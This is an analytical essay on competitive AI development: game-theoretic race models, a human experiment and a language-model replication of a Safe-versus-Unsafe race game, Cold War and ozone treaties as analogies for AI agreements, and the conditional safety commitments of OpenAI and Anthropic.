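Fudenberg and Koh also model two firms, though they think their results may apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, while the safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is beyond that level. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to current positions and not to past behaviour. Racing is the only such equilibrium when the danger is low, racing and pacing are both possible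 when it is intermediate, and only pacing is possible when it is high. This resembles the progression from Preemption through Trust to Safe Harmony, although Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier in their model but does not guarantee it. Even if the safe level rises almost as fast as a firm can develop, both firms still race under some conditions. A pause can also come too late, because capabilities already beyond the safe level stay dangerous until safety research catches up, which takes longer the further ahead they are. In the pacing equilibrium, two equally advanced firms stop and wait if they are slightly past the safe level, but keep racing if they are far enough past it.

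## What people and language models do in a simulated AI race

The formal models show what selfish players should do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid several hundred people to play a simple AI race to see what they would actually do. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A month later, both joined a larger group that gave the same game to language models.

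### The rules and the money

Participants played online in random, anonymous pairs, each representing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. After each round, the players saw each other's choice and position. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race was nine rounds long and players didn't know which round would be the last.

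Each round paid a player these points, worth two pence each:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Players who tied ran the same kind of risk, while losers ran none.

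Suppose a race lasts ten rounds and neither player ever changes course. Two Unsafe players each collect 20 points from the rounds and 50 from the tied prize. They keep these 70 points with a probability of 0.9 at the lowest risk and 0.1 at the highest, so they can expect 63 points or 7. The other totals follow in the same way:

| Choices in all ten rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
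|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both Unsafe | 63 | 28 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 111.6 | 49.6 | 12.4 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, there is no dilemma, because a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. In a race of average length, two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe ones only when the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent.

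At maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, the table looks like an assurance game, but players could also play Safe in some rounds and Unsafe in others. Against a rival who always plays Safe, playing Unsafe in one round in ten is enough to win by half a step. Even at the 90 per cent maximum, that one round carries only a 9 per cent risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 101 points instead of 60. A player who always plays Safe is therefore easy to exploit at every level of risk.

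### Higher risk made little difference

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe play, and measured it by having each participant choose one of six gambles. The data supported neither prediction. Participants in both groups played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

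The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, whose members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. One caption in the paper reverses this difference. The gap is weak evidence that risk matters, because it only just reaches statistical significance in a test that treats two players in the same race as independent. When the researchers allowed for the pairing, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant. The groups also differed in where their members came from, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

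### Answering risk with risk

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. These analyses are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose them after seeing some of the results, so the findings need to be confirmed with new data.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest analysis, a rival's Unsafe move went with 83 per cent higher odds of Unsafe play (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For example, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one. A link this strong would rarely appear by chance if none existed.

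That figure applies only to players who had just played Safe and were roughly level with their rival, because the analysis includes interaction terms, which let the effect of one circumstance depend on another. The coefficient for the rival's move is 0.4 higher for players who had just played Unsafe, but this difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

The interaction terms matter much more for race position. Adding up the coefficients shows how each extra step ahead changes the odds that a player chooses Unsafe:

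| What happened in the previous round | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | 1.23 |

After a round in which both played Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe and the one behind was more likely to. The paper takes its title from this result. The p-value is 0.048, but it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. A simpler analysis without interaction terms finds no significant effect of position. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they copy a reckless rival.

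The evidence for copying has weaknesses. In a second analysis, which the researchers had planned in advance to test risk appetite, the coefficient for the rival's move is only 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. That analysis may understate copying, because it gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play and may attribute some of the players' influence on each other to that level. But both analyses could also overstate copying, because neither accounts for the round number. If players generally became more reckless as the race went on, some of the apparent copying could come from that.

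### Four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model to find out which habits the game rewards. In a simulated population of 100 players, the less successful tend to copy the more successful and occasionally switch strategy at random. The model has four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move, like tit for tat.
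- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

When players closely copy successful strategies, Always Unsafe prevails at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 per cent and Conditionally Safe at 90 per cent. Always Safe never prevails, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move.

In a ten-round race against an Always Unsafe rival, the best opening depends on the risk of a setback. A player who also races from the start ties and can expect 28 points if the risk is 60 per cent, but only 7 if it is 90 per cent. A Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round, races from then on and finishes just behind. It wins no prize, but losers can't suffer a setback, so it is certain to keep 18.6 points. That is less than the expected score from a tie at 60 per cent risk, but more than at 90 per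 cent.

In this version of the model, nearly everyone plays Unsafe at the two lower risk levels and hardly anyone does at 90 per cent. The participants' use of Unsafe did not fall so sharply. Simulated players matched their behaviour only when they copied success weakly and switched at random more often. The four strategies may describe some of the participants, but the match is loose.

The experiment grew out of earlier evolutionary models by Han and others. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that a developer's interests conflict with society's only under certain conditions, so regulating every race alike could backfire. In some long races, society did better when developers took more risks. These results held with several competitors and when a setback hit all of them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises models of this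 kind for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and leaving out the social setting. The same criticism applies to the experiment, where the prize is 100 points and a player can earn only 6 to 24 points from ten rounds.

### A danger that only the winner faces

The experiment leaves out the main fear behind calls for cooperation, that one developer's haste endangers everyone. Here a careless winner harms only itself, and a player can escape the danger by losing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether shared danger would make people more careful, since they would suffer from a disaster whoever caused it, or less careful, since their own restraint would no longer keep them safe.

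The study also didn't test whether cooperation works. Participants couldn't talk, make promises or agree on penalties, and every participant had a rival, so the study had no comparison group without competition. They played for a few pounds, whereas company heads and governments have far more at stake and answer to shareholders or voters. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits. They still recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, which is a reasonable idea to test but goes beyond their data. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on the study.

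The experiment offers modest evidence that people are more likely to take risks after their rival has done so. This pattern also means that they were more likely to play Safe after their rival had, which conditional cooperation depends on.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, began by rerunning the main analysis on the published human data and got coefficients within 0.002 of the originals, which confirms the calculations. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants.

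They then had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Five of the seven are small, cheap versions and not their makers' strongest systems. For those five, the percentage of Unsafe choices at each risk level was as follows, with the human figures from the second round onward for comparison:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
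|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Unsafe in 33 and 22 per cent of the first five rounds. Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

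People also varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in the players' first five rounds, and the humans showed all of them. About 13 per cent of all players fitted none of the patterns, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns 95 per cent of the time, and the two Claude models almost always followed one of two. A model can match the human average without playing like a person. GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next choice, whereas the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did.

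The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Telling a model that it represented a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the main series of races with three, four and five competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time as the number of players grew, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily. This is poor evidence against the theory that each extra rival makes restraint harder, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

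It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but got the next state of the race right only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. Describing the same game through a different story raised its rate of Unsafe play from zero to as much as 33 per cent.

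These results are weak evidence of how people or governments would race. They matter more if companies and governments let AI systems negotiate or make strategic choices for them, because the outcome could then depend on which model they use and how they instruct it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) raises the same concern about a wider range of games, in which models from different providers compete similarly but cooperate to different degrees.

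### War games with teams and negotiation

War games are less controlled than the two-player experiment, but they include much of what it leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and they can negotiate and face a shared disaster. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), there are usually four teams and a game takes four to five hours. Facilitators who looked back on 43 games over four years concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. However, the danger of racing in a war game depends partly on what its designers and facilitators believe about AI, so these games are better for studying how players reason than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

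The choice of scenario can matter just as much. One player described two AI Futures tabletop exercises in which one government took the danger unusually seriously. In one game it was the American government, which led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other it was the Chinese government, which the player pointed out had much less leverage, and the AI systems won easily. Two games are too few to show that leverage made the difference.

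## Three earlier treaties: nuclear tests, biological weapons and the ozone layer

Governments and companies have had to choose between racing and cooperating with weapons, profits and lives at stake, and their record is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air after 1963 and never started again. The Soviet Union promised in 1972 to give up biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. Countries that agreed in 1987 to halve their use of certain chemicals that destroy the ozone layer later decided to phase them out altogether. Much of the difference depended on what a party could gain by cheating, how soon the others would notice and what they could do about it.

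### Nuclear tests

Testing shows a country whether a new weapon works, so each nuclear power had a reason to keep testing even if it wanted all of them to stop. But tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout. In March 1954 the United States exploded a device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific that was almost twice as powerful as expected, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat got radiation sickness. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* describes how alarm over fallout spurred efforts to reach a ban, which took eight years to succeed.

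Most of the argument was about verification, which is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said that a ban needed no inspectors because other countries would record any explosion. President Eisenhower replied that other countries could be sure of detecting only the largest explosions. Two years later, experts from both blocs proposed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. They also wanted on-site inspections, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. New American tests then showed that telling the two apart was harder than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year, the United States insisted on at least seven, and they never agreed on a number.

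Meanwhile, the three nuclear powers paused testing without a treaty. The pause began in November 1958, and the Soviet government said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. In May the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to test too. It resumed testing on 1 September, although France had not tested again and neither the United States nor Britain had broken the pause. The United States followed two weeks later. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* records 59 Soviet tests in 1961 and 178 tests by all countries in 1962, more than in any other year.

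A narrower ban ended the deadlock. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for a treaty that left out underground tests, an idea he had rejected a year earlier when the Americans and British proposed it. The three powers finished the text in ten days. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides trusted their existing instruments to detect violations. Underground tests remain legal as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. The treaty has no inspections or penalties, and a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The main consequence of a breach was that the other side would soon know about it and could start testing again.

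The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, partly because it still let them develop weapons through underground tests. By Fedchenko's figures, they carried out 1,177 underground tests after 1963 and none in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign, and they exploded 69 devices in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, concludes that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

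Detection has improved since then, but being able to detect a breach is evidently not enough to make governments want a ban. When North Korea tested a bomb underground in 2017, seismic stations abroad located it to within a few kilometres. A treaty banning all nuclear tests, with its own monitoring network, has been open for signature since 1996. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, it had still not entered into force in October 2025 because nine key states had not ratified it. Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

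### Biological weapons

On paper, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes much further, forbidding its members to develop, produce or stockpile any biological weapons. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, it has 189 parties and no end date, and no party has left, although any may do so on three months' notice.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Members may keep germs and toxins for vaccines and other protective or peaceful purposes, and equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A legal laboratory and an illegal one may differ mainly in what their owners intend. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

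The two superpowers had different incentives to cheat. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because its nuclear arsenal made them seem unnecessary. Its position was close to what is called Safe Harmony in the models, where a state holds back regardless of what its rival does. For the Soviet Union, a secret programme offered the prospect of a weapon that the United States had given up. And if Soviet leaders suspected the Americans of cheating, the convention gave them no way to check.

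The Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an outwardly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a breach but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. Detecting the breach therefore took more than fifteen years, and the Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for it.

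A treaty without inspections also makes it hard for a compliant government to disprove accusations against it. Finke notes that in 2025 the United States accused Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, while Russia has accused the United States of creating illicit laboratories in Ukraine. The convention provides no routine way to settle such accusations.

### The ozone layer

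Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and air conditioners, destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. When one country cuts its CFCs, every country benefits, including those that cut nothing, so each would like the others to make the cuts. A country that cuts alone also risks losing business to producers elsewhere.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 therefore had to change what countries gained by staying out. Its original text froze each member's CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then lowered the limit to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990).

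The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A minimum-participation rule like this removes much of the fear that prevents restraint in an assurance game, because no party is bound by its promise until enough others have made the same one.

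Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Within a year they had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and bans on products containing CFCs were to follow. From 1993, a member that sold CFCs to a non-member could no longer subtract those exports when it calculated its own consumption. Each country that joined made staying out more expensive, because non-members lost another market. A non-member could escape the import bans by obeying the limits and reporting its data.

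Poorer countries used few CFCs and did not want to give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. The treaty let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay the cuts by ten years. Its original members promised to help arrange subsidies and loans, and an amendment adopted in London in 1990 created a fund for this purpose. The amendment came into force in August 1992, according to a United Nations handbook.

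The protocol also made it fairly easy to tighten the limits later. Expert panels had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If the members could not agree unanimously on deeper cuts, a two-thirds majority could impose them on everyone, provided it represented at least half of the members' total consumption. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists five amendments between 1990 and 1999, which extended the limits and added chemicals, with the aim of reducing the use of all the listed chemicals to zero.

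The Montreal Protocol was weaker on verification. Members reported their own production and trade up to nine months after the end of each year, and the 1987 text left the question of how to treat violators to a later meeting. Air measurements provide an independent but slow check. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, began to rise after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China a year later, after which emissions fell. The cheating did some harm, but the ozone layer changes slowly enough that the other members still had time to respond.

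### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the American company that invented CFCs, made about a quarter of the world's supply and sold $600 million worth a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. It initially opposed further rules, saying that any damage to the ozone layer would be gradual, so governments could wait for better research. According to Smith (1998), the company led the industry's resistance in the first half of the 1980s, then lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for a binding agreement and deeper cuts.

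DuPont did not agree to stop making CFCs until March 1988. *DuPont: A Case Study in the 3D Corporate Strategy*, a hostile account by the environmental group Greenpeace, quotes the company's 1987 testimony that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Early in March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making the chemicals. According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, a scientific panel reported later that month that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. DuPont announced a phase-out three weeks after its refusal, saying the new findings had convinced it that the 50 per cent cut was too small.

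Others see a commercial motive. According to Greenpeace, Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, believed the industry backed the protocol because the patents on CFCs had run out and a worldwide phase-out would let companies sell newer, more profitable compounds. Maxwell (1997) argues that DuPont's economic interests shaped the treaty, along with the ozone hole over Antarctica and the threat of American regulation.

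These explanations fit together fairly well. The patents had already lapsed when the chairman turned the senators down, so their expiry cannot explain why he gave in three weeks later. The science can explain the timing, but a company convinced by science alone would have had less reason to object to unilateral rules in particular. If the American government was likely to restrict CFCs anyway, DuPont was better off with a treaty that also restricted its foreign competitors and created a world market for substitutes. Falkner (2005) concludes more broadly that companies help to shape such agreements because they control much of the technology the agreements depend on.

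### SALT and START

The superpowers also tried to limit their nuclear missiles directly. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to agreements in 1972 and 1979, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in 1991.

The first SALT agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, which satellites can count. It did little to stop either side from improving its missiles, for example by putting several warheads on each. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) calculate in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that the second SALT agreement cut launchers and bombers but would have allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. START reduced missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent.

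Negotiators also had to decide how long these treaties would last and how a party could leave. START ran for 15 years, with extensions of five years, and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Its eventual successor, New START, ran for ten years with a single extension of up to five, and required three months' notice for withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

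A treaty with no end date can fail too. In 2002 the United States withdrew from an indefinite treaty limiting missile defences. In 2019 it left another, on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of breaking it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty on AI, cites the 2019 case as an example of a treaty ending because a departure made it ineffective.

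Leaving a treaty openly at least gives the other parties time to respond, whereas a secret breach gives them no notice. For an agreement to cap the computing power used to train AI, Finke recommends a five-year term and a four-month notice period for withdrawal. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months.

### Do states keep treaties that ask for little?

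Most governments keep most of their treaties, and political scientists disagree about how encouraging that is. The managerial school, which includes Abram and Antonia Chayes, takes this as evidence that punishment hardly matters. Its members think most breaches come from vague rules, weak administration or changed circumstances, and they recommend consultation, technical help and openness.

Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who supports budget cuts. She counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts and finds no more in her own district than in one that rehearses far more. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to be broken. Judging compliance therefore requires knowing a treaty's depth, meaning how far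 it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

In one example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. The more a treaty lowers tariffs, the more a country gains by cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95, two rounds of retaliation are enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The test ban and SALT fit this view, since states complied with both and neither required much of them. The Biological Weapons Convention fits it too, since a major power broke its ambitious ban, which had hardly any enforcement. So does the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Downs and colleagues describe as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most violations. The United States missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those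 it knew about.

Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the early cuts came before countries ratified it. It later became much more demanding, which makes it the best evidence here that an easy first agreement can lead to a demanding one. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they doubt that it can go much deeper without more enforcement. They point out that world trade rules gained stronger penalties as they became stricter. The Montreal Protocol does not settle whether they are right, because it had trade restrictions from the start and cheaper alternatives made the later cuts easier. START is weaker evidence that agreements can deepen, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

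Both sides can learn from a change in the rules for oil tankers that made breaches easier to see and more expensive. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships routinely exceeded the limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner some $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

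### How far AI resembles these cases

How well these treaties compare with AI depends on whether outsiders can see the restricted activity, whether they can tell it apart from ordinary civilian work, and whether a short breach could decide who wins.

| Activity | Visible to outsiders? | Separate from civilian work? | Could a short breach be decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Mostly | Unlikely |
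| Biological weapons work | Rarely | No | Unlikely between nuclear powers |
| CFC production | Yes, but slowly | No, but substitutes exist | No |
| Missile launchers | Yes | Yes | Unlikely with large arsenals |
| Training advanced AI | Buildings yes, their use hardly | No | Disputed |

A large data centre is easy to find, but it is hard to tell what it is doing. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed SALT as a model for limiting how fast AI systems improve themselves. A columnist in The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. An AI agreement might therefore work better if it followed the tanker rule and regulated equipment that inspectors can examine, such as chips. It would still have a similar weakness to SALT, which allowed the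 sides to add warheads to a fixed number of launchers. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a cap on computing power, through better data and algorithms.

Civilian use is a harder obstacle. The test ban also forbade peaceful nuclear explosions, because nobody could reliably tell them from weapons tests. That gave up little, but a similar ban on advanced AI would give up far more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI's verification problems with those of biological weapons, and warns that agreements without credible checks may add little security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that many proposals address these problems by limiting narrow, well-defined military capabilities, or by relying on norms and openness where checks are impossible. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason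 to doubt that norms alone would restrain a government that expects a large advantage. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can restrict a profitable civilian product, but in that case substitutes were available. AI companies would be in DuPont's position only if safer systems could earn them as much as the ones they gave up.

The greatest difference may be how quickly a hidden breach could have serious effects. More than fifteen years of hidden weapons work did not win the Cold War for the Soviet Union, and several years of illegal CFC production did not ruin the ozone layer. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, so a breach that stayed hidden for a year could reverse it. That would matter only if the leader could turn a brief advantage into a permanent one. Countries would then need strict limits and quick detection from the start, which none of these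 treaties combined. Otherwise, they could start with modest limits and tighten them, as they did for CFCs.

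## Company safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Frontier AI developers have no treaty with one another, but each has published its own safety rules, and what those rules require often depends on its rivals. A company may promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do, or only if they stop too. It may also reserve the right to lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. The wording matters because each company's restraint depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

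### How one breach can spread

Suppose companies A, B and C all have strong safeguards and each earns 3 points a quarter. If A alone lowers its safeguards, it releases products sooner and earns 5, while B and C earn nothing. If all three lower them, each earns 1. Over two years, each company earns 24 points if nobody changes anything. If A lowers its safeguards at the start, the totals depend on how B and C respond:

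| Response of B and C | A earns | B and C each earn |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their safeguards | 40 | 0 |
| They lower them after two quarters | 16 | 6 |
| They lower them after four quarters | 24 | 4 |

Company A gains 16 points by lowering its safeguards if companies B and C have promised to keep theirs whatever happens, but loses 8 points if they keep theirs only as long as A does and respond within two quarters. Their conditional promise can therefore sustain cooperation, provided A believes it and expects them to notice a breach within a year.

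If companies B and C are allowed, but not required, to lower their safeguards when company A does, A is less deterred because it can't be sure they will follow. B and C also have no obligation to restore their safeguards if A restores its own. The permission can also spread a breach to a company that would otherwise have ignored it. For example, C might consider A too small to matter, but lower its safeguards after B does so in response to A.

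Mistakes can spread in the same way. Three companies that each judge two rivals make six judgements. If each judgement has an independent 10 per cent chance per year of wrongly finding a breach, there is a 47 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

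OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival depends on how close the rival is to AGI and whether OpenAI trusts it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, stepping aside would lower the risk of disaster, because the leader could take more precautions without a runner-up close behind.

However, OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the clause covers only a project that would reach AGI before OpenAI does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that another year or two of the current trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By that estimate, Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-conscious, might already be inside the two-year window, but OpenAI could answer that it is at least as close. The clause may therefore never be triggered when two developers are level, which is often the most dangerous position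 in the formal models.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The clause's status has since become unclear. In April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles without mentioning the clause, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not say that, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

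Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That sounds more like a joint pause than helping a rival win. He also wants to keep superintelligence out of the hands of a few companies, which would be hard if OpenAI put its resources behind a single project.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, matched safeguards to what a model could do. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's AI outgrows its safety procedures,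 as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 protection that it could not yet provide. Anthropic could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if theft was the problem, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Anthropic also promised to "pause training" of any new model at least as capable "until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

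Anthropic promised to stop regardless of what other developers did, with one exception. A footnote let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then supposedly add little to the danger. To use this exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

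Anthropic's pledge seems to have done some good while it was practical to keep. According to Anthropic (2026), the pledge pushed the company to build better filters against dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable.

But a company that writes its own rules can also loosen them. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. The company argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against such theft.

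### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. One of several reasons Anthropic gave was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act on such ambiguous evidence.

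The political climate had also turned against regulation, and Anthropic thought one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that describes security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version, in force since July, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

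An agreement between rivals would address the fear of falling behind, but it would not make biological tests more conclusive. Amodei gives another reason for flexible rules, one that would hold even if a company had no rivals. He warns that a fixed list of requirements can lead companies to devote 95 per cent of their compliance effort to things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the largest risks.

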